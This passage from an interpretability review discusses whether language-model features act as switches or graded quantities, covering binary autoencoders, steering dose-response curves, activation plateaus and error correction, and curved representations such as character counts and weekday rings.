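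The comparison of prediction losses is also a little unfair to the binary coders, because both kinds had the same number of active features. By Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, 65 features with 7-bit strengths take as many bits as 96 on-off features. The binary coders' higher loss shows that strengths carry information the model uses, but a larger number of on-off features might carry it too.

A neuron that is always either on or off may still not have a single clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one binary neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model can predict that token with certainty, but in the other three it must split its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the model always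 splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports no overly frequent features. Cho and colleagues also used on-off values, but added a penalty on the information content of the features across each batch of examples. The frequent features may therefore come partly from how Quirke and colleagues trained their coders. However, Cho and colleagues score a feature by how far it departs from its own average, so one that is nearly always on stands out mainly when it is off. This could make frequent features look rarer than they are. In four of five settings, their method found more interpretable features than any alternative they tried, though with a lower average score than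 a TopK SAE.

They also measured how the error in rebuilding the activations changes with the number of levels. In one layer of Llama 3.2-1B, the error was 0.0110 with two levels per feature, 0.0077 with four, 0.0070 with eight and 0.0066 with sixteen. Most of the improvement came from going from two levels to four, so a feature's approximate strength seems to matter more than its exact value. Similarly, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that rounding strengths to about 5 bits, or 32 levels, barely changed the error for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Both results concern how well the autoencoder rebuilds its input. A substitution test would measure the effect on the model's output, which can be large even when the rebuilding error is small.

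The codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues discard strength more thoroughly, because they choose codes by the activation's direction and ignore its length. The network therefore has to represent any graded value through its choice of codes. In their Wikipedia model, increasing the number of codes per attention head from eight to 64 recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the codebooks. This may be because several codes together can represent a strength, but the additional codes may instead represent more concepts.

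### Features that are active on many tokens

Continuous SAEs have frequent features too. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. To find out whether these were an accident of SAE training, they deleted the directions of the frequent features from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no frequent features. When they instead deleted the directions of the same number of rarer features, the new SAE learned frequent features again. The residual stream itself must therefore contain something that is often active.

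Most of the features that were active on over 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because its feature activations can't be negative. If z ranges from −3 to 3, one feature can represent ReLU(z) and another ReLU(−z). Each feature is off about half the time, even though z has no off state. Treating the two features as switches therefore splits a continuous quantity at a point that may have no special role in the network's computation.

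Some of the frequent features represent quantities. Several track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. The combined activation of one pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Other pairs look more like switches. In one text, a pair seemed to alternate between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer, and in another between healthcare and a press conference. One member would stay active for a long stretch. Steering towards one member moved the model's text towards that member's topic, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether the strength of the activation within a stretch mattered.

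These results suggest that the frequent binary features Quirke and colleagues found may be fragments of graded quantities rather than mixtures of unrelated meanings. For example, position in a sentence matters at every token, but a binary coder can represent it only in pieces, such as "past the fifth word" and "past the tenth". Each piece would fire on a large share of tokens and look meaningless in a handful of examples. One could test this by checking whether the features' firing correlates with the token's position and the model's uncertainty.

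### Steering at many strengths

Researchers steer a model with an SAE feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream as the model generates text. Repeating this at many strengths gives a dose-response curve. If the feature acts like a switch, one might expect the curve to be flat, then jump, then be flat again.

Curves of roughly that shape also occur without any switch. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%, and each unit of steering adds 1 to its score and leaves the other scores unchanged. The token's log-odds then rise in a straight line, but the final softmax turns them into a probability that curves upward like a threshold, reaching 50% at a steering strength of 4.6 and 99% at 9.2.

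Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that the total probability of a concept's tokens rises in this S-shape. The probability of most single tokens instead rises to a peak and then declines, as it does for "mild" in the temperature example. The researchers tested the theory on eleven language models, but with directions calculated from contrasting prompts rather than SAE features.

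The scoring method can also create a threshold. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest steering strength at which a feature raises a model's refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached that mark, nearly all at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Even a gradual curve crosses the 10-point line if it rises far enough, so this measure shows how much steering a feature needs but doesn't show whether the response is abrupt. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports a "flip point" on curves that rise steadily.

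Averages can also hide abrupt switches. If a model switches abruptly from complying to refusing at a different steering strength for each of 100 prompts, the average refusal rate rises smoothly. A more informative test would be to increase the steering strength in small steps on one prompt at a time and check whether the log-odds of refusing bend sharply.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that a feature's label may hold only over part of its range. In Qwen3-1.7B, they steered with a feature whose strongest examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained a disclaimer. Strongly suppressing the feature cut this to 3.1%, as expected from the label. But amplifying it also cut the rate, to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000.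 At 500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only 12 of 96 answers were free of obvious repetition.

A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers and every answer used a collective "we", while 89% of the texts stayed intact. A screen of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent switch of style, but this doesn't show that such cases are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths where its style changed. Another Qwen feature, for humans making art, produced more philosophical vocabulary as its strength increased, though the amount dropped slightly at the maximum.

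More strength still made a difference once these features were on, which is some evidence that they aren't switches with a single "on" state. But the strengths were very large. A strength of 500 is about a third of the typical length of Qwen's residual stream on the prompts, and a network with real switches may not work properly at values that never occur in normal use. The five strengths were also too widely spaced to show how sudden the change is.

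### From a clean label to a switch

People usually infer that a feature is a switch from its label without stating the argument. For the Arabic feature, the argument would have three premises: the text that activates the feature is in Arabic script, text either is or isn't in Arabic script, and a feature that represents a yes-or-no property affects the network only by being on or off. The conclusion would be that the feature is a switch.

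The first premise is true of strong activations but much less true of weak ones. The second holds for Arabic, though it would not hold for temperature. The argument fails at the third premise, because the Arabic feature's effect grows with its strength. A feature's label describes the inputs that activate it, but whether the feature is a switch depends on how the rest of the network uses its values.

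A feature's activation pattern can be a poor guide to the effect of steering it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares activation-based scores with measured steering effects. Among the highest-scoring features, the typical score was 130 to 400 times the steering effect, and scores had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

A substitution test could replace the third premise with a measurement. The researcher would leave the SAE unchanged, set each feature to its average active strength whenever it is on, and record how the model's predictions change. Quirke and colleagues instead retrained their coders, which changed the features as well as their strengths. If the HTML tag feature always has a strength near 4 when it is on, using its average would hardly affect the predictions, while using the temperature feature's average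 would make them much worse. The researcher would have to test features one at a time, because a small average loss could hide a few features whose exact strength is essential. Quirke and colleagues propose a coder with both binary and continuous features, letting the data determine how many of each.

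## Plateaus in a model's response to changed activations

An interpolation experiment moves a model's whole activation vector, in small steps, from its value on one prompt to its value on another, whereas steering moves an activation along one feature's direction. Sometimes the output barely changes for most of the way and then changes suddenly. Researchers call the flat stretches plateaus.

### The interpolation experiment

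*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". These two prompts differ only in the last token, but the model's top prediction is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in".

They ran the model normally on each prompt and recorded the residual stream at the last token, just after the first layer. Call these two vectors A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, replaced the vector at that point with the blend

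A + α(B − A)

and let the remaining layers run as usual. The blend equals A when α is 0 and B when α is 1. For 50 values of α in that range, they measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved from its original value, and divided this by the distance at α = 1. The relative distance therefore starts at 0 and ends at 1.

A graded quantity that passes through the later layers unchanged gives a straight line, since moving a tenth of the way from A to B moves the output a tenth of the way. A switch gives a flat line near 0, a jump, and another flat line near 1. The curve's steepest slope distinguishes the two cases. It is 1 for a straight line and greater for any other curve, because the average slope is always 1. At a slope of 10, one of the fifty steps produces about a fifth of the total change.

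Janiak and colleagues took their measurement before the network converts its final vector into probabilities. The softmax in that conversion can make a steering curve look like a threshold, but it can't cause a jump in their measurement.

### Stable regions

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, three hand-written pairs of dissimilar prompts gave the flat-jump-flat shape. The gap between the scores of the top two predictions changed in the same way. Three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions" and similar prompts share one. The straight lines are weaker evidence than the jumps, because dividing by the total distance makes a small drift within one region look the same as a large, gradual change.

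The team then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books through Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models had sharper jumps. Untrained OLMo models gave almost straight lines, and the curves sharpened as training went on, so the plateaus come from training and not from the architecture alone.

The regions may have less to do with meaning than the hand-written examples suggest. In Qwen2-0.5B, prompt pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently shared the same last token, while pairs above 10 had different ones. One low-slope pair has a sentence about selling furniture and another about striking up a tune, both stopping at "the". After a single layer, the vector at the last token probably still mostly identifies that token, so the plateaus at this depth may largely reflect the vocabulary, which is already discrete. Inserting the blend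 after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B still produced a jump, though a smoother one.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". However, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in one Gemma model, Gemma-2-9B, though they rotated the activation instead of blending it in a straight line.

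A neuron's gate can open or shut without making the output jump. When Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of each blend, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had changed sign, but the output had usually jumped only once. This count is a minimum, since it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that changed and changed back. Stable regions are therefore much larger than the polytopes of the piecewise-linear picture, and a list of open gates would distinguish a huge number of states that lead to nearly the same output.

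### How layers build up a plateau

In 2025 Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim looked for the source of plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They recorded the activations after every layer and found that each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little steeper. The number of layers between the blend and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

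To find which component caused the plateaus, they froze either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average over all the blends. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs were also most sensitive to their inputs at the boundary. A version of the model without layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component, had almost the same plateaus. However, other researchers had made that version by modifying and fine-tuning an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so normalisation may still contribute in models that have it.

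No single layer has to act like a switch for this to happen. Suppose x is a blend's position between the two endpoints, and each layer changes it to

3x² − 2x³

Each layer applies a gentle S-curve with a steepest slope of 1.5. A blend that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.002 over six layers, while one that starts at 0.6 moves similarly towards 1. Together, the six layers have a slope of about 11 in the middle. Someone who examined one layer at a time would see only slightly curved, graded responses.

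Layers also correct one another in a different way, but this doesn't explain plateaus. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The two layers' contributions have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus but don't show this effect. The reversal is also roughly proportional to the previous layer's contribution, so it shrinks all contributions by about the same fraction instead of pulling activations towards fixed levels.

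### The error-correction reading

A network that computes with many overlapping features has to remove the interference between them before errors build up. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reasoned that small disturbances to real activations should therefore have little effect on the model's output. They rotated real activations in GPT-2 Small in random directions, and the predicted probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

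They attribute this to a random disturbance being spread across many directions. A 40° rotation moves the activation sideways by 64% of its length, but in 768 dimensions the shift along any one feature's direction is typically only about 2% of that length. If later layers respond to a feature only above a threshold, shifts this small have little effect. A push towards another real activation is concentrated on perhaps a few hundred features, so it should cross the thresholds sooner.

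The second prediction also seemed to hold at first. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later built a better set of random directions for comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and Heimersheim now thinks the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference.

Heimersheim and Mendel's third prediction was that plateaus would surround artificial activations made by adding and removing SAE features, but it did worse than the others. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) replaced the active features of real activations with others about as rare, keeping the original strengths. In their most careful version, they also matched each feature's overlap with the strongest one. When they pushed real activations towards these artificial ones, the output jumped at almost the same distance as for real targets,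 but the plateaus around the artificial activations were weaker than those around real ones. Either SAE features differ from the features that the network corrects, or adding up a plausible set of features isn't enough to produce a plateau.

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory that inspired the experiment, objected that the results don't require superposition. A model that handles real text correctly must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its response around real activations has to be fairly flat, but it doesn't have to be consistent around random vectors. Heimersheim agreed that the results can't distinguish networks with superposition from those without it. But he replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the layers suppress a disturbance, and that suppressing it still requires some kind of error correction.

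### Blends that the model never produces

No English word is halfway between "very" and "in", so no prompt produces the activations in the middle of that blend. Training never directly shaped the model's response to them, and the jump may be a reaction to a meaningless input. The choice of path can matter. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that blending the activations for two weekdays along a straight line made the output jump between non-adjacent days, while following a curve fitted to real activations made it go through the days in order.

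Using only real inputs avoids the problem, because the results can't come from artificial blends. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compares the internal vectors that six models produce for ordinary numbers. In every model, at each of the main layers examined, a description that adds extra distance where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100, fitted better than a purely continuous one. But a number's written form also changes abruptly when it gains a digit, so the models may simply be preserving a discontinuity in the text.

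Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether the boundaries depend on the endpoints being real activations. They moved an activation around a circle through two others, which keeps its length constant, and measured how fast the output of several layers changed. A barrier is a stretch of fast change between two stretches of slow change. They found barriers between real activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, but generally not between synthetic activations with matching statistics. For a randomly chosen real pair and synthetic pair, the real pair had the higher barrier about 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation.

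So the barriers are specific to real activations, but they still lie between those activations, in space that may contain no real ones. Changes in activation length are more direct evidence of what happens to an unnatural state. Real activations usually get moderately longer from layer to layer. Synthetic ones often shrank at first, but their growth approached the normal rate after several more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement back towards natural regions. If they are right, the later layers turn an unnatural blend into something closer to a natural state, and the final output is less of an artefact than the objection assumes. But growth in length is still an indirect sign, because two vectors can grow at the same rate and remain far apart.

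### Jumps in any classifier

A language model has to predict "quiet" in one case and "a" in the other, and it gains little from a smooth transition between them, so any classifier trained on such a choice may develop a jump. Jacob Zavatone-Veth and colleagues have found that trained classifiers stretch the space near their decision boundaries. The curves sharpen during training, which fits this explanation as well as it fits error correction.

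The comparisons with random vectors show that not every pair of points has a jump between them, but two random vectors may not lead to confident, different predictions. A stricter control would match the real and synthetic pairs by how much their predictions differ.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific prediction of the error-correction theory. If the network removes interference but keeps features, it should respond more readily to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push spread over two. They took candidate directions from contrasting prompts, such as sentences about "he" and "she", and measured the angle at which each direction, or a mixture of two, broke the plateau. They then fitted an exponent p to the shape of the boundary. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go

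2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as far as a single direction, measured by the sine of the angle. With p = 2, the mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance, so neither direction is special. If each direction had its own completely independent threshold, p would be infinite and the mixture would have to go 41% further.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for the contrasting-prompt directions and 2.19 for SAE features, compared with 1.97 to 2.02 for three kinds of control direction. The contrasting-prompt result also held in five other models. This is good evidence that the models respond differently to some directions, but the effect is small: at p = 2.3, the even mixture has to go only about 5% further. The true p may be higher, because in a toy network with known features it was between 3 and 3.4 but fell to about 2.3–2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

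An exponent above 2 doesn't imply discrete levels. A network whose response is x³ + y³ has p = 3, but its output varies smoothly with both x and y. The result also doesn't rule out the classifier explanation, because a classifier with separate boundaries for language and gender could also respond more readily to a change in one than to a mixture of the two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention learned robustness unrelated to error correction as another possible explanation, along with a mechanism that returns activations to a lower-dimensional surface without singling out feature directions. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features.

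### Applying the restoration test

Plateaus are some of the best evidence of restoration in transformers. In GPT-2 Large, a blend of activations A and B that starts near A gets closer to A's path with each layer, relative to the distance between A's path and B's. The blend's absolute distance from A's path could still grow if the two paths separate even faster. A relative decrease can be enough for reliable computation, as it was in one of Chung and colleagues' recurrent networks.

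But the restoration test here applies to the whole activation vector, which can be stable even when a variable inside it is graded, as on a line attractor. If a network preserved one graded quantity this way, almost any random disturbance would have little effect, because it would barely change the activations along the direction that encodes the quantity. The response would look like a plateau, even though rounding the quantity to two levels would badly damage the output. A flat response to random disturbances is evidence that the network removes noise, but only weak evidence about how many values its features take.

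Blending between prompts gives stronger evidence of switching because it moves the activation along a difference that the model uses. But that difference usually involves many features, so a jump from "very" to "in" could come from one binary feature, several features with different thresholds, or graded features that together change the prediction.

Experiments along the direction of a single concept are more informative. Finlayson and colleagues found two basins, or low-sensitivity regions, along the direction from English to Chinese in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With the preceding context removed, activations in one basin led to English tokens and activations in the other led to Chinese tokens. The team then set the steering strength separately for each token, to move its activation to the least sensitive point of the Chinese basin. On general web text, this raised the share of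 Chinese tokens to 77.9%, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the gain was only one percentage point. The position of the basins is therefore of some use for steering, and language looks fairly switch-like in these layers.

The output can still vary within a basin. The "mist" and "dust" prompts seem to share a basin, yet the output changed steadily as the blend went from one to the other. If small differences within a basin carry information about context, replacing every activation in it with the basin's centre could make the model's predictions much worse. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated structure at this scale, because activations for the same token in slightly different contexts may lie along a low-dimensional curve or surface.

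## Quantities and cycles represented as curves

Many concepts, such as temperature, year and the number of characters in a line of text, have more than two values, which come in an order. In several language models, researchers have found the values of such concepts arranged in order along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. On the linear view, each concept would instead have one direction, and the length along it would give the value. If networks worked by switches, each value would have its own on-off feature.

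### Why one direction or many switches fall short

Suppose a network stores a count from 1 to 150 as a length along one direction. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, so components respond mainly to the vector's angle. If the rest of the vector is perpendicular to the count's direction and ten times as long as one unit of count, the vectors for 1 and 2 are 5.6° apart, but those for 149 and 150 are only 0.03° apart, which makes large counts almost impossible to distinguish.

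Giving each of 150 character counts its own perpendicular direction would make them easy to distinguish, but it would take 150 dimensions. It would also put 41 no closer to 42 than to 150, so an error of one character would look the same as an error of a hundred. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a curve avoids both problems. On a curve, neighbouring counts are close together, distant ones are well separated, and all the vectors can have a similar length.

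*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) argues that a bend also lets later layers compute more functions of the value. Components read the residual stream through weighted sums. If the stream contains only a temperature t, a weighted sum plus a constant is a straight line in t, but if it also contains t², the sum can be any parabola. "Unbearable" can then score higher than "mild" on both freezing and scorching days, and lower on days in between. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference in score of 0.4t² − 4t + 7 is 7 at both ends and −3 in the middle. The points (t, t²) lie on a curve in two dimensions, although temperature is a single quantity.

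### Adding up curves instead of directions

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear view to what they call an "additive mixture of manifolds". A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve, a ring or a surface. Each concept has its own shape, and each value of the concept is a point on it. An activation is the sum of one point for each concept present in the input:

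x = Σ φ_i(m_i), summed over the concepts i in S, with each m_i in M_i

Here S is the small set of concepts present, M_i is the shape for concept i, m_i is a position on that shape, and φ_i converts the position into a vector. In the simplest case, the shape is a ray, a straight line that starts at zero. Then φ_i(m_i) is a strength times a fixed direction, and the formula becomes the ordinary linear view. A ring is slightly more complicated:

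φ(θ) = r(u cos θ + v sin θ)

The directions u and v are perpendicular, and r is the ring's radius. The ring takes up two dimensions, but a single angle θ gives the position on it. If all the shapes together need more dimensions than the network has, they are in superposition.

Modell and colleagues also multiply each concept's vector by a number for how strongly the concept is present. On a ring, the angle could then give the day of the week, and the distance from the centre could give the strength.

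Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks fit this definition exactly. They call their use of the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", because they observe only a finite set of activations that seem to lie along a curved shape. Any such set has gaps, and a researcher who draws a smooth curve through the points assumes that the curve continues across them. Modell and colleagues allow a concept to have separate values as well as continuous ones, so seven isolated points in a ring also fit their theory. A curved arrangement is therefore compatible with both discrete and continuous computation.

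### How a Claude model decides when to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues' study is the most detailed account of a network using such a curve. Much text on the internet has a fixed line width, such as 50 characters. To predict where the lines end, a model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it belongs on the next line.

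The team took varied prose, wrapped it to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and ran it through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. By the third line, the model predicted the correct line breaks with high probability. They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variance.

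A linear formula could also predict the count from the residual stream, with an R² of 0.985. Such a formula would work just as well on a curve that advances steadily along one direction while twisting through others, so the good fit doesn't show that the network uses only that direction.

Removing the count's dimensions from an early layer substantially increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. Another experiment, on the "aluminum" prompt, replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

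To find the end of the line, the model compares the count with the line width, which is also represented as a curve. Some attention heads make this comparison by rotating one curve relative to the other. An attention score is a dot product, so it is large when two vectors point the same way. Before the rotation, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count aligns almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain, whatever the line width.

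This comparison wouldn't work with a single direction, because the attention score would be the count times the width. A line with 45 of 60 characters used would then score higher than one with 45 of 50, even though the first line has more room left.

One head can't estimate the number of remaining characters precisely enough, because its output is similar for 5 and for 17. Several heads with different offsets together give a clear estimate. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular dimensions, and a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary that the researchers fitted in three dimensions ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

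The final decision is yes or no, but the count behind it doesn't seem to take 150 separate levels. A classifier the team trained to read the count in an early layer was typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap there. However, the curve consists of averages over many texts, which can look smoother than the individual activations.

### Rings of days and months

The best-known curved features are circles that represent the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them by grouping SAE features with similar directions and examining the activations that each group reconstructs. They looked for groups that don't split into independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. In GPT-2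 and Mistral 7B, the days and months lay around the circles in calendar order.

To see whether models use the rings, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the rings but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a ring isn't enough for a model to calculate with it.

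The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the ring and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new correct answer scored 2.58 higher than the old one on average, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. When they used the ring from the SAE instead of one fitted to these prompts, the difference was 2.01.

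These interventions moved activations from one day to another, so they show that the seven positions matter, but not that positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues accept that the days form clusters with nothing between neighbours. But when they used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activation shifted slightly towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They took this as evidence that the ring represents continuous time.

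*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between days on the ring represent times of day in Llama 3.1 8B, and found little support for this. Clock times moved an activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were about 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not by position between days.

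The network's response also had seven separate zones. When the team moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, like the plateaus between dissimilar prompts. Later layers were 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the ring at points between days as at the days' own positions. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Part of the effect came from the scores of the weekday names, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those names from the output.

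Activations from ordinary web text also left gaps between the days of the week. The researchers took 32,799 excerpts that ended in a day of the week and made seven versions of each, one for each day. The context shifted all seven activations in roughly the same way. After the researchers subtracted that common shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

The distance from the centre of the ring, however, seems to be graded. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", less certainty about the day moved the activation inwards instead of around the ring towards the other day. When the two days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. This fits the version of the definition in which a concept has both a value and a strength. The day seems to take one of seven discrete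 values, while its strength varies by degree. The researchers did not test whether later layers use this inward movement, so it could still be a by-product of the wording.

### What the shape of a curve reveals

If the days are seven separate states, the statistics of text could explain why they still form a ring. In the word-compression experiments of Prieto and colleagues, the names of the months were yes-or-no features. Neighbouring months tend to appear together, and a standard analysis of these correlations places the twelve months in a circle before any network is involved. The trained network had the same circle, so a ring can come from purely binary features without a continuous variable.

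To interpret distances along a curve, Modell and colleagues assume that the cosine similarity of the vectors for two nearby values of a concept depends only on the distance d between the values. If this similarity is g(d²), with g(0) = 1, then the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2g(d²), which is about −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each small step along the curve is then √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step in the concept, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for longer paths. The length of a path along the curve should therefore be proportional to the distance in the concept, even if the curve twists so much that straight-line distances are misleading.

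They checked this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, and their spacing matched the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released the model, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose the logarithm after the calendar scale had failed to match, so the logarithmic fit needs testing on other models. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, the spacing of dates of the year matched the calendar with a correlation of 0.97, but only after the researchers had reduced the vectors to a few dimensions. The dimensions they discarded often had a clear structure too.

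These results are good evidence that models encode order and distance, not just a set of unrelated labels. But a hundred separate states at the right distances from one another would pass the same checks, because the analysis uses only the years that occur in the text.

### Steering along a curve

Researchers can test the space between known values by steering a model's activations through it. Bhalla and colleagues did this for nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age, colour, years and days of the week. For temperature, they used 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 63 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They sorted each concept's values into five to ten ranges, averaged the activations in each range, and moved one prompt's activation along straight lines from each average to the next.

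After the words ", which is", the probabilities of "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning" rose and fell smoothly along the path. Steering from Wednesday to Thursday also changed the probabilities of the day names smoothly.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs along such a path are by steering at layer 28 of the same model and calculating how much its output probabilities differed from those it gives without steering. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along a straight line between the same two days. For ages, it was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the straight line. Distances along the curve also predicted differences in the output much better than straight-line distances did, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.36 for ages.

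The team's clearest continuous example was a small network they trained to predict the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. Steering along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering in a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. The car can be anywhere in the valley, so the points on the curve between two positions correspond to real situations.

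For weekdays, whether the response is smooth depends on the layer steered. Using the same prompts as Wurgaft and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues got a smooth response when they steered the position of the answer at layer 28, but steps when they steered the weekday in the question at layer 2. Layer 28 is close to the end of this 32-layer model, so few later layers could sharpen a gradual change into a jump. Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19, with about a dozen layers remaining, so their smooth curves are somewhat stronger evidence. Steering temperature at layer 2 would be a better test.

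Another concern is that many of these curves come from templated prompts. If 150 prompts differ only in the temperature, most of the difference between their activations must come from the temperature, so a clean curve is almost guaranteed. In Gupta and colleagues' web text, the spread of activations for the same weekday was 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Wurgaft and colleagues note that their simple domains and synthetic text made it easy to isolate a concept. The character-counting curve is less open to this objection because its prompts were ordinary prose with only the line breaks changed.

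Weekdays are also a poor guide to quantities, because no day falls between Monday and Tuesday, while 63 degrees lies between 60 and 70. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays and left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. A continuous representation is still the more plausible reading for temperature and character counts, but it needs the same tests.

### Capturing a curve or tiling it

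Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can capture the whole curve with a small, fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. The same features are then active for every value, and only their strengths change. Two features would be enough for a temperature curve in two dimensions. The SAE can also tile the curve with local features, each active on only part of it. The researchers call this shattering if the features hardly overlap, and dilution if many redundant features overlap.

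The first test of SAEs used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including rings, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four features active at a time. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more they became diluted.

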